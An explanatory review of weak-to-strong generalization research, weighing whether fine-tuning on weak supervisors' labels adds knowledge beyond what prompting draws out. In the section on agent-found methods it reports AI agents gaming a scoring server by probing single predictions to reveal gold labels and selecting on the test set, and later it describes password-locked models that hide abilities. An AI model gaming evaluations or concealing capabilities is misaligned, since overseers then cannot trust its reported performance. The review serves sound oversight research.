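The 2023 OpenAI experiment used the same base models for both methods and reported zero-shot and 5-shot scores across the full range of model sizes. It used only one prompt per task and did not report the spread of scores, so it gives convincing evidence of the large gap between the methods for small models, but much less convincing evidence of which method scores higher for the largest ones.

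## Do weak labels still help once the model is prompted well?

Weak labels can make a well-prompted model more accurate, but mostly on items where the model is unsure and its supervisor is more reliable. Several methods try to exploit this by combining the supervisor's label with the model's own answer, and they differ in how they decide which to trust.

### Averaging the label with the student's own answer

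In the OpenAI experiment, the confidence loss was the one method that generally beat prompting for the largest students. It trains the student towards a weighted average of the weak label and the student's own rounded prediction, with weight $\alpha$ on the prediction. If the rounded prediction is 1 ("correct"), the target is at least $\alpha$, even if the weak label is 0. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.5, the weak label for an item can't push the student's prediction on that item to the other side of 0.5, although training on other items still can. The weak labels therefore have most of their influence early, while $\alpha$ is still rising. The OpenAI team made two passes through the data and raised $\alpha$ over the first fifth of training, so students had trained on about 40% of the weak labels when $\alpha$ reached its final value.

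A student trained with this loss will mostly keep its initial predictions, whether they are right or wrong. This fits the OpenAI results, in which the loss greatly helped the largest students but did not help small ones.

EleutherAI tested the loss on Llama 3 8B with a supervisor with half a billion weights. The loss beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets. If it made no difference, it would win on at least that many only about 1% of the time. But the evidence for an average benefit was weak (p = 0.135 on a paired t-test and 0.079 on a rank-based test). Most likely, the loss usually helps slightly but occasionally does more serious harm.

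Other ways of giving the student's beliefs more weight did not help at this scale. EleutherAI had the trained student relabel its own training data and trained a fresh copy on the result, twice, without consistent improvement. It also discarded the 10% of weak labels that disagreed most with a probe of the student's activations, which did worse than ordinary training. EleutherAI suggested that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the model knows about these tasks. It did not compare the students with a prompted model, so we can't tell from its results whether a prompt would have done the same.

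The OpenAI team also tried multiplying the supervisor's and student's probabilities. For example, if the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being correct and the student gives it 80%, the products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "correct" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "incorrect", which rescale to 63% and 37%. Unlike the rounded version, this reflects how sure the student is. In the team's early tests, it improved on naive fine-tuning for two language tasks but did less well than the confidence loss. In Lang and colleagues' experiments with Qwen-14B, the two methods were within 2 points of each other in all six pairings of supervisor and task.

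### Methods that AI agents found

The product treats every weak label as equally trustworthy evidence. AI agents at Anthropic found a method that instead estimates how much to trust each label. Wen and colleagues asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion weights, on labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. The agents could run experiments and share findings, but they had no access to the gold labels. A server scored their predictions by performance gap recovered (PGR).

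The three yes-or-no tasks were choosing the better of two chat replies, checking solutions to mathematics problems and checking computer programs. Each had a second test set that differed from the training data. For example, student models trained on ordinary competition problems also had to check solutions to problems from the AIME, a harder American competition.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including naive fine-tuning and a form of self-labelling, and also ran a zero-shot prompt. Most of these baselines had a PGR of around 0.2, and the best on the chat task reached 0.23. The zero-shot prompt was one Anthropic had used with its own pretrained models. If it is the assistant-style prompt discussed in the previous section, which may be poorly suited to classification, the prompting baseline may be too low.

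After five days and about $18,000 in computing costs, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task. The other methods they found, described below, vary widely in how much they rely on the supervisor.

| Method | PGR on chat | What the student contributes | What the weak labels contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-Consistent Search with evolution strategy | 0.93 | A direction in its activations that may track truth; answers that stay the same when the two replies swap places | Which end of the direction means "better"; how much weight each example gets; an initial round of training |
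| EM posterior | 0.78 | Its prompted answers | Noisy evidence that corrects those answers |
| Overlap density | 0.75 | Its internal representation of each example, used to pick the half of the data where the labels look most consistent | The training labels |
| MDL curriculum | 0.68 | Nothing beyond ordinary training | The training labels, with the supervisor's most confident half first |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Predictions on data held out from its training; how quickly it learns each example | The labels behind those predictions |

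The MDL curriculum used no prompted answers, yet its score was about three times that of the human-tuned baselines, so some of the improvement came from using the same weak labels better. The method at the top of the table is nearly the opposite, because its last stage uses no labels. That stage makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves towards those that make its answers more confident and consistent. Running the method without the initial training on weak labels would show how much of the 0.93 depends on the supervisor.

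### The prompt as a starting belief

The EM posterior method comes closest to answering this section's question, because it starts from prompted answers and adds the weak labels as evidence. It works as follows:

1. It asks the untrained base model which reply is better, using three prompt templates and both orders of the replies. The six answers are differences in log probability between "A" and "B".
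2. For each item, it records the average of the six answers, how much they vary, how confident the supervisor was, and whether the two models agree.
3. From these features it estimates how often the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. It chooses the estimates that make the observed weak labels most probable, so it needs no gold labels.
4. It combines the prompted answer and the weak label by Bayes' rule and softens the result where confidence is low.
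5. It fine-tunes the student on these probabilities, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's reliability, and recomputes the labels. It does this twice.

EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating hidden values (here, the true labels) and refitting the model that depends on them.

Suppose the prompted model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, and the supervisor prefers B. On items like this one, the supervisor wrongly picks B 35% of the time when A is better, and rightly picks B 70% of the time when B is better. The updated probability for A is

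$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.35}{0.70 \times 0.35 + 0.30 \times 0.70} = \frac{0.245}{0.455} \approx 0.54$$

The supervisor's disagreement has removed most of the model's confidence without changing its answer. Other invented cases show how the result depends on both models:

| Prompted probability that A is better | Supervisor's reliability on such items | Weak label | Updated probability that A is better |
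|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | As above | A | 83% |
| 70% | As above | B | 54% |
| 70% | Right 52% of the time | B | 68% |
| 50% | As above | B | 33% |

If the supervisor is equally reliable on both kinds of item, a weak label should overturn the prompted answer only when the supervisor's reliability exceeds the model's confidence. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time can correct a model that is 60% sure, but not one that is rightly 80% sure.

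A supervisor can therefore be less accurate than the prompted model and still useful. Imagine that the model is 95% sure on half the items and 55% sure on the rest, and that it is right as often as its confidence implies. Its accuracy is 75%. A supervisor that is right 70% of the time on both halves is worse overall, but following it on the uncertain half raises accuracy to

$$0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.70 = 82.5\%$$

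The benefit disappears if both models find the same items hard. If the supervisor's 70% accuracy comes from 85% on the easy half and 55% on the hard half, its labels don't help.

The method evaluates the supervisor partly against the prompted answers. When the prompted model is confidently wrong about a whole class of items, the fit will therefore tend to treat the supervisor's disagreement as error and discount the labels that could have corrected the model.

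### Results on other tasks and a larger model

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on the mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. Anthropic reports a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code for the best method. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's zero-shot predictions, which were much weaker on code. A method that relies on prompting can therefore fail on tasks where prompting works poorly, which is where weak labels are most needed.

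The team also adapted the EM posterior method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspected that their prompt was the problem, because they had tried only a one-token choice between A and B and had not let the model reason first. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would work with a better prompt.

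The agents' scores on the chat task are also too optimistic, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so use the test set as a validation set. One tactic was to train with many random seeds, keep the best-scoring model and use it to train the next. Another was to change the prediction for a single item and see whether PGR rose, which reveals the gold label. Anthropic disqualified the entries it identified as cheating, but picking the best of many honest submissions also inflates the score. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence, though the researchers could tune settings there too.

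Some agents also did well without using either the supervisor or the student's knowledge. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct. On code, agents wrote tests and ran the programs. The researchers had chosen the chat task for the main competition because it was harder to exploit in these ways.

### Choosing between two labels

For each item, Lang and colleagues use either the strong model's own answer or the weak label, instead of blending the two. They test the strong model on ARC, a set of school science questions with gold labels, and record which questions it gets right. They then train a classifier on top of the model to predict the probability that it will answer a given question correctly. When the strong model trains on a new task, it uses its own answer if that probability is above 80%. Otherwise it uses the weak label, adjusted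 slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

With Qwen-1.8B supervising Qwen-14B, this gave the best result on all three tasks. The table also shows two partial versions of the method.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning on weak labels | 88.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% |
| The same, while also training the classifier but ignoring its output | 90.0% | 82.6% | 82.3% |
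| Choosing between own and weak labels, without the adjustment | 90.2% | 83.1% | 83.1% |
| Full method | 90.6% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Strong ceiling | 93.4% | 89.9% | 89.7% |

The full method gained about 2.5 points over naive fine-tuning on every task. Most of that gain on SciQ and BoolQ, and over a third of it on CosmosQA, appeared when the student trained the classifier alongside its main task but didn't use it to choose between labels. Training the classifier uses gold labels, and the practice at judging science answers may have helped directly. Choosing between labels accounts for the rest of the gain, which is under a point on SciQ and BoolQ.

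With the much weaker GPT-2 as supervisor, choosing between labels did more to prevent harm. On BoolQ, where the confidence loss left the student less accurate than GPT-2, the full method reached 68.6%, compared with 65.9% for naive fine-tuning.

The classifier has to work on tasks without gold labels, and its reliability there varied. After training on ARC, it separated questions the model could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on CosmosQA. On GSM8K its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while a classifier trained on GSM8K itself reached 0.69. A student that used the ARC-trained classifier on school mathematics would choose between its own answers and the supervisor's roughly at random.

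*Trust Functions* (2026) also treats the problem as deciding which weak labels to believe. It notes that most earlier methods judge labels by the models' outputs, such as their confidence or whether two models agree. It cites evidence that a model's internal activity can reflect the right answer even when its output is wrong. If so, a method that reads this activity directly could recover knowledge that a prompt fails to bring out.

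### Using weak examples to ask the question

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) use weak labels only to show the strong model what the task is. They put some weakly labelled examples in a prompt, have the strong model answer the remaining questions, and then fine-tune it on its own answers rather than the weak labels. In effect, this builds the result of few-shot prompting with weak labels into the model's weights.

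Their case against training on the weak labels directly is partly mathematical. They model each possible task as a linear function, with the strong model as a mixture of them, and prove that the expected error of naive fine-tuning is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \varepsilon_w^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 \varepsilon_s^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_w^2$ is the supervisor's squared bias, $\varepsilon_s^2$ is the strong model's squared bias before training, and $\eta$ measures how strongly training holds the student near its starting point. The full bound has another nonnegative term. With $\eta = 1$, a quarter of each squared bias remains however many labels the student sees. If the student re-answers the questions itself, the weak examples only need to identify the task. The chance of picking the wrong task falls exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt, but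 more slowly if the supervisor is noisier.

The proof assumes that the strong model can already do the task, so it doesn't cover a supervisor that teaches something new. It also assumes that the supervisor's errors never point towards a rival task. A supervisor that shares popular misconceptions would break this second assumption, since its errors would fit the task of predicting what most people believe.

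In the main experiment, small models told to talk like pirates supervised GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini. Falcon 7B, for example, said in pirate language that John Wayne had played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. Given other weak examples in its prompt, GPT-3.5 answered in the same style but correctly named Paul Newman. GPT-4o then graded the trained students from 1 to 10 for content and style. These are GPT-4o-mini's scores on questions from TruthfulQA, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor:

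| What GPT-4o-mini trained on | Content | Pirate style |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answers, prompted with weak examples | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Answers from GPT-3.5, itself trained on the weak answers | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| One weak answer and one of its own for each question | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The last row shows a substitute for the confidence loss, which the team could not apply because OpenAI does not release the models' weights. Mixing in the student's own answers kept the content accurate but removed most of the style, which was the only thing the student could learn from the supervisor. Less style was lost with some other supervisors, such as Gemma (5.65). Relying on the student's own answers can therefore make results worse when those answers reflect the wrong task.

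The researchers told the supervisors to talk like pirates but never told the students, so the weak labels carried information that a one-sentence prompt could have given the students. The experiment shows that weak examples can replace a missing instruction, but not that they add anything to a good one.

The mathematics experiments are a better test of that, because the chat models already try to solve the problems before fine-tuning. On GSM8K and MATH, naive fine-tuning on weak solutions often made the strong models substantially worse. Training on re-answered questions improved GPT-3.5 Turbo, but GPT-4o-mini gained little. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only if the student beats the same strong model with no weak supervision. Many results with a positive PGR would not meet that standard.

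### What the supervisor gets right and the student gets wrong

All these methods work better when the supervisor is right on examples the student gets wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how often this happens. Goel, Strüber and colleagues trained three strong models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from four weak models of 1 to 3 billion, using the confidence loss and 15 of the OpenAI team's language tasks. They also recorded the strong models' accuracy before this training, which PGR leaves out.

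| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on gold labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the gold-trained student right | 89.2% |

Training on weak labels raised the student's accuracy by 7.4 points and left it 3.3 points more accurate than its supervisor. The supervisor was more accurate than the untrained student, unlike in the comparisons where prompting wins. It is unclear how much of the 7.4-point gain a better prompt would have produced. If careful prompting had raised the starting accuracy to 80%, the weak labels would have added only 2.5 points.

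The researchers then looked at the test items on which the supervisor and the gold-trained student disagreed. When only the gold-trained student was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time. They attribute this to elicitation, since the weak labels could not have supplied the answers. When only the supervisor was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to knowledge learned from the supervisor.

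The averages in the table give a rough estimate of each contribution. Only the gold-trained student was right on about 10% of the items (89.2 − 79.2), and only the supervisor was right on about 2.9% (89.2 − 86.3). Multiplying these shares by the two success rates gives about 7.2 points of the trained student's accuracy from the first group and 1.2 from the second. The supervisor's own knowledge therefore contributes far less than elicitation to the final score.

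Even the 1.2 points may overstate what the student learned from its supervisor. Two copies of one model trained on the same gold labels would make somewhat different mistakes, so the second would get some examples right that the first got wrong. Measuring how often this happens would show how much of the 42.2% exceeds ordinary variation between training runs.

Stronger evidence that the difference between the models matters comes from comparing tasks. Goel and colleagues built a similarity score that compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

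$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Suppose a supervisor is right on 79% of yes-or-no items and a student on 75%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.25, or about 64.5% of items. If they actually agree on 80%, the similarity is (0.80 − 0.645) / (1 − 0.645), or about 0.44. The published score applies the same idea to the models' probabilities instead of their final answers.

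The more similar the supervisor and the untrained student were on a task, the less the student gained from weak labels (r = −0.85). Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, since a student has more to gain from a much more accurate supervisor. With that difference held constant, the correlation was −0.35, still statistically significant. Anyone with a supervisor and a prompted student could compute their similarity before training as a rough guide to whether the weak labels are worth using, but they would need some gold labels to estimate each model's accuracy.

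The same study suggests that useful disagreement may become rarer. Among 130 public language models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

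## Does a strong prompting baseline show that weak labels added no knowledge?

No, although it does show that much of a student's accuracy was available without them. The inference from a strong prompting baseline has four steps:

1. A student fine-tuned on weak labels is more accurate than its supervisor.
2. The student either knew what it needed for this extra accuracy before fine-tuning or learned it during fine-tuning.
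3. With a prompt that contains few labels or none, the same model is about as accurate.
4. So the extra accuracy is no evidence that the student learned anything from the weak labels.

The conclusion is modest, and most of it holds up. But claiming that the labels taught nothing needs a much better argument than claiming that there is no evidence they taught anything. The invented example from the first section helps show the difference. The supervisor scores 70%, the student 80% and the strong ceiling 90%, and this time the strong model scores 78% from a prompt.

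### How much of the gain a prompt explains

The student's performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5, as before. Measured from the prompted score, the result is much smaller:

$$\frac{80-78}{90-78} = \frac{2}{12} \approx 0.17$$

The student scores ten points higher than its supervisor, but prompting alone achieves eight of those points. That leaves two points to attribute to the weak labels, and even those are doubtful, because rewording a prompt can easily change accuracy by more than that. On a 1,000-question test, two points is 20 questions. If someone found a prompt that scored 80%, it would match the student, and no gain would be left to attribute to the weak labels.

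So a strong prompt removes most of the evidence that the PGR of 0.5 seemed to provide. But the two points are a net change, which can be small even when many answers change from wrong to right and many others from right to wrong.

### Equal accuracy on different questions

The same two scores, 78% and 80%, fit very different results on individual questions. Here are two possibilities for a test of 100 questions:

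| Questions (invented) | Nested result | Scattered result |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 78 | 66 |
| Only the fine-tuned student right | 2 | 14 |
| Only the prompted model right | 0 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 8 |

Fine-tuning added two correct answers and lost none in the nested result, but added 14 and lost 12 in the scattered result. In the second case, the student might have learned 14 answers from its supervisor and copied 12 of its mistakes, yet the averages would barely change.

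The scattered result doesn't prove learning either, because a new prompt can also change a model's answers without any training. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller OpenAI models and recorded which answers changed. On a test of whether 49 statements counted as hearsay under US law, the new prompt fixed seven of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers and broke six, a net gain of one even though 27% of the outcomes changed. For GPT-4o-mini, it fixed eight and broke nine. A new prompt alone could therefore produce about as many changes as the 26 in the scattered result. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, only 6% and 14% of the two models' outcomes changed, so researchers would have to measure this background rate on their own task.

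The nested pattern is also easier for a statistical test to detect than the scattered one. With 1,000 questions in the same proportions, the nested result has 20 gains and no losses, which would happen by chance about once in 500,000 tries. The scattered result has 140 gains and 120 losses. If each changed answer were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a difference at least that large would occur more than a fifth of the time.

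The supervisor's answers are more informative. If the supervisor was right on nearly all of the 14 gains and wrong on nearly all of the 12 losses, the student has moved towards the supervisor's answers. If it was right on the gains no more often than on other questions the prompted model missed, the content of its labels probably didn't cause the gains. Goel and colleagues made a similar comparison, using a gold-trained model instead of a prompted one. They found that the student reverted to its initial tendencies more often on new questions than on its training questions, so some of what it learned from the labels apparently didn't carry over to new questions.

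### What a good prompt shows and a bad one doesn't

If a base model gets 78% from a zero-shot prompt, the knowledge behind that score came from pretraining. Nearly the same conclusion holds for a prompt with five weak labels, since five labels contain far too little information to teach a subject. The conclusion is weaker for a prompt with hundreds of gold examples, because large models can learn some new rules from a long prompt.

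A low prompted score does not show that fine-tuning added knowledge. If the prompted model in the example had scored 55%, the 25-point gap between it and the fine-tuned model might have come from a poor prompt. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, they answer poorly and can seem to lack those abilities. Fine-tuning on a small number of high-quality demonstrations was often enough to bring the abilities back, even when the demonstrations covered only a restricted part of the subject.

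Even when a model isn't locked behind a password, its low score can partly reflect a failure to specify the task. This happened when the models that Canavan and colleagues tested tracked politics instead of truth.

Prompted accuracy is therefore a lower limit on what a model can do, apart from sampling error and lucky choices of prompt. A better prompt can raise it, so that less of a student's accuracy appears to come from training. With a bad prompt, much of that accuracy appears to come from training whether or not the student learned anything.

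A strong prompting baseline shows that the knowledge was available in the model before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned student may still have learned its answers from the weak labels.

### "Already known" and "learned" are not clean alternatives

The second step of the argument assumes that the extra accuracy has one of two sources. In some settings, a student can beat its supervisor with no prior knowledge of the subject. If the supervisor applies a simple rule with random errors, a student that learns the rule and ignores the errors will do better than its supervisor, and it will have learned the rule entirely from weak labels. Theoretical work has found versions of this in models with no pretraining, as Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

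Yao and colleagues argue that this is not what happens in language models, and their experiment tests the question well. They kept the supervisor fixed and varied how much pretraining the student had, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, both public models. The tasks were to judge which reply was more helpful or more harmless. With the earliest versions, including the first 15 or so of Pythia, the student essentially failed to beat its supervisor. Its accuracy then rose with further pretraining before levelling off and fluctuating. The weak labels played the same role throughout, so the improvement has to come from the student's pretraining.

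They also found that a linear probe's accuracy on each saved version predicted the weak-to-strong result well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is somewhat expected because they measured the student's accuracy with a linear layer on top of a frozen model, which is nearly a probe itself. They didn't report a prompted score for each version, so the experiment shows that weak labels need pretrained knowledge to work with, but not whether the labels add to it.

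Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe a case where "known" and "learned" are both fair descriptions. In their mathematical model, judging an answer means measuring an input along one particular direction in a space of $d$ dimensions. Pretraining has told the student that the direction lies somewhere in a smaller subspace of $s$ dimensions, but not which direction it is. The weak labels let the student find it, and the number of examples it needs grows as

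$$s^{3/2}$$

apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on $d$. With $d$ at 10,000 and $s$ at 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples. Training the supervisor on the same task takes about $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$ correctly labelled examples, where $p$ measures how hard the task's signal is to detect. With $p = 4$ this comes to about 10 billion. These figures ignore constants, and the student's result assumes that nearly all of its training inputs fall within the right subspace.

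One could call fine-tuning on weak labels elicitation, because pretraining supplied nearly all of what the student uses, or learning, because the student didn't have the direction until it saw the labels. A strong prompt helps to choose between these descriptions, because if a one-sentence instruction already gets the model to use the right direction, the labels weren't needed to find it.

A graded measure avoids the choice altogether. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how long a computer program has to be to make a given model reach a given score:

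$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length of } P : \text{score of } P \text{ with access to } \theta \text{ is at least } \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the model's weights. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training data or a set of changes to the weights, so prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on the same scale. Without adaptation, none of the three pretrained models scored above 30% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. That is too short to encode school mathematics, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the weights. Reaching 78.4% took a program of roughly 150 kilobytes, more than 250 times as long.

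These lengths are only upper limits, because a shorter program may exist. Still, they suggest asking how much information fine-tuning had to add for each point of accuracy, which is a better question than whether it taught the model anything.

### How much 2,000 weak labels can carry

The same idea puts a limit on the labels themselves. Suppose a supervisor gives 2,000 yes-or-no labels, each with a 75% chance of being right. Using the formula from the discussion of unstated tasks, the most they can carry about the right answers is

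$$2000 \times (1 + 0.75\log_2 0.75 + 0.25\log_2 0.25) \approx 2000 \times 0.189 \approx 377 \text{ bits}$$

At the running example's 70% accuracy, 2,000 labels would carry about 237 bits of information. Picking one task from 1,000 equally likely candidates takes about 10 bits. At 75% accuracy, 2,000 labels could provide nearly 38 times that much, and 53 labels might be enough.

On this reading, the labels mostly specify which question the model should answer. That takes very little information, and a good prompt can supply it in a sentence, which would explain why the two methods end up so close. The 377-bit limit also means that weak labels can't pass on a large body of knowledge, since 377 bits is about 47 characters of uncompressed plain text at 8 bits per character.

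But the limit doesn't show that the labels added no knowledge, because a couple of points of accuracy don't take much information either. Suppose the test covers 1,000 separate yes-or-no facts. The prompted model has learned 560 of them and guesses on the other 440, which gives its 78%. To reach 80% it has to learn 40 more facts, since it was already guessing half of them correctly. That takes about 40 bits, and reaching the 90% ceiling would take only 240. In principle, the labels could supply the entire gain, but this is unlikely on most benchmarks because the test questions are different from the training questions, so a fact learned from one label rarely comes up again.

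The figure of 377 bits also assumes that every label is equally reliable. If the supervisor is certain and right on half the questions, guesses on the other half, and reports its confidence, its average accuracy is still 75%, but its labels carry 1,000 bits about the right answers. The 2,000 yes-or-no labels can hold up to 2,000 bits in total, and whatever doesn't describe the right answers describes the supervisor's mistakes, which a student can also learn. Burns and colleagues found students copying their supervisors' errors, so the labels did add information, though not knowledge of the task.

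Training on 2,000 questions also exposes a student to the style and subject matter of the task, whatever the labels are. The label-free training step helped the OpenAI team's reward-modelling students in this way, so some of what a student gains from fine-tuning may not come from its supervisor.

### Whether pretraining leakage undermines the argument

Burns and colleagues, who ran the original comparison, raised the strongest doubt about the third step, where the prompt matches the student. As mentioned earlier, they conjectured that overlap between pretraining text and the test tasks (pretraining leakage) helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting should work especially well on tasks that are likely to appear in ordinary text. A future system's most advanced abilities might come from other kinds of training and never appear in text as worked examples, so prompting might fail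 where fine-tuning still worked.

Mallen and Belrose similarly think that the success of few-shot prompting depends closely on how near a task is to the pretraining data, and that training-based methods are more likely to generalise. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) starts from the same premise, that learning from a prompt can't work if the test tasks are totally unrelated to the pretraining tasks.

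However, leakage should help fine-tuning too, and it matters which kind of leakage is involved. A model may have seen the facts, which raises the scores of the prompted model, the student and the ceiling together. Or it may have seen the form of the question, which mainly helps the prompt, because fine-tuning teaches the form anyway. Suppose a researcher could remove each kind from the running example:

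| Accuracy (invented) | Supervisor | Prompt | Student | Ceiling | Share of the gap above the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 70% | 78% | 80% | 90% | 0.17 |
| Without familiar forms of question | 70% | 65% | 79% | 90% | 0.56 |
| Without familiar facts | 62% | 68% | 70% | 80% | 0.17 |

Only the middle row fits the conjecture. Even there, the student's lead over the prompt doesn't mean that it learned anything new from its supervisor, since the student already has the facts from pretraining and fine-tuning just draws them out more effectively. The conjecture is therefore a good objection to the claim that a prompt is enough, but a much weaker objection to the claim that weak labels mostly draw out existing knowledge.

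Burns and colleagues left testing their conjecture to future work, and some later experiments bear on it indirectly. Fine-tuning did better than prompting on the odd-or-even sums described earlier and, for most models, on strings from an invented language the models had learned. Both results fit the conjecture, but the experiments used correct labels and tasks that were unfamiliar in both form and content, so they can't distinguish between the rows of the table. The image experiment with AlexNet and DINO removed leaked text, but it also made prompting impossible.

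A more direct test is possible with models whose pretraining data is public, such as the Olmo models. A researcher could measure how much each test question overlaps with that data, in both facts and wording, and check whether the gap between prompting and fine-tuning on weak labels grows as the overlap shrinks.

### What the ceiling measures

If the gold training set is large, the model may learn new things from it, which would raise the strong ceiling. That would explain the 10 points that Shrivastava and colleagues gained from larger gold sets.

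Results from Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest the same. The accuracy of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, levelled off on GSM8K only with a program of about $5 \times 10^{10}$ bits (6.2 gigabytes), roughly the size of the whole model at 16 bits per weight. If the last few points of accuracy really take that much information, "drawing out what was there" describes them poorly, though a much shorter program might reach the same accuracy.

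Suppose that six of the 90 points in the running example came from new learning, so the model's own knowledge was worth 84%. With 84% as the ceiling, the student's PGR would be 10/14, or 0.71, and the student would have recovered 2 of the 6 points between the prompt and the ceiling, or 0.33. Both scores improve because the standard ceiling includes what the model learned from gold labels.

The same problem affects any attempt to sort a student's answers into "drawn out" and "learned" by comparing it with a gold-trained model, as Goel and colleagues did. The gold-trained model may have learned some of its correct answers from the gold labels. If a student trained on weak labels gets the same questions right, it may also have learned the answers from its labels, which were noisy but accurate enough on average.

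### Same accuracy, different internals

Training can also change a model without changing its score. Burns and colleagues measured this with linear probes on the final layer of their strong models and averaged the results over some of the language tasks.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on gold labels, original model | 72% |
| Probe trained on gold labels, after fine-tuning the model on weak labels | 78% |
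| Fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels closed 60% of the performance gap between the probe and full gold fine-tuning. A probe on the weakly trained student also did noticeably better than the student's own answers. So the weak labels made the right answers easier to read off the model's activations, even where the student still answered wrongly. Prompting can't have this lasting effect because it doesn't change the weights.

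It is harder to say whether this counts as added knowledge. The team took it as evidence that training makes the intended concept more salient. Fine-tuning on any labels for these questions, including random ones, might also have changed the final layer in a similar way. A control with random labels could test this.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) compared the internal representations of prompted and fine-tuned models in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama and Mistral models multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and fine-tuned each model until it was about as accurate as with a five-example prompt. They then examined how each model's representations of the questions clustered. With the five-example prompt, the early layers of Llama 3 8B grouped questions by subject. These clusters scored 0.82 on a scale from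 0 (no match with the subjects) to 1 (a perfect match), compared with less than 0.27 when the prompt had no examples. After fine-tuning, the clearest clusters appeared in the later layers, which grouped questions by answer letter.

The two models reached equal accuracy by different computations, so a prompt matching fine-tuning's accuracy is weaker evidence that fine-tuning did the same thing as the prompt. The difference doesn't show that fine-tuning added knowledge, and grouping questions by answer letter looks more like learning how to report an answer than learning the answer. The experiment also used correct labels, and weak ones might have a different effect.

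### Which claims survive, and how to test the rest

When prompting matches a student fine-tuned on weak labels, the student's beating its supervisor is no evidence that the supervisor taught it anything. The weak labels were also unnecessary for most of the accuracy on that task. But this doesn't show that the student learned nothing, or that other tasks don't need supervision. On every benchmark where prompting caught up, the task could be stated in a sentence. A model can learn an unstated preference, like the one in Wen and colleagues' poem task, only from outside information such as labels.

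The cleanest way to find out whether weak labels add knowledge would be to invent 1,000 facts, say about companies that don't exist, and train only the supervisor on them. The strong model couldn't know these facts, so its prompted accuracy on yes-or-no questions about them should be 50%. Researchers would then fine-tune the strong model on the supervisor's labels for half of the facts and test it on reworded questions about all of them. Any reliable accuracy above 50% on the labelled half would have come from the supervisor. Accuracy on the other half would show how much of the improvement came from learning which answer is more common.

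The reverse experiment tests elicitation. The researchers train the strong model on facts the supervisor never sees, and hide those facts behind a password. They fine-tune the student on the supervisor's labels for ordinary questions, then ask about the hidden facts without the password. If the student answers correctly, the weak labels have elicited knowledge they couldn't have contained. The password experiments have already shown that good demonstrations can elicit hidden knowledge, but it is still unclear how far labels with many errors can do the same.

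A third test could use the saved versions of Pythia and OLMo, and it needs no invented facts. Yao and colleagues already have the accuracy of weakly supervised students at hundreds of points in pretraining. Testing several prompts at each point would show whether students start to beat their supervisors at the same stage as prompting starts to work. If fine-tuning works much earlier, weak labels do something during that period that prompts can't. Researchers could then plant facts in models from that period to find out whether the labels add knowledge or only draw out what the model already knows.
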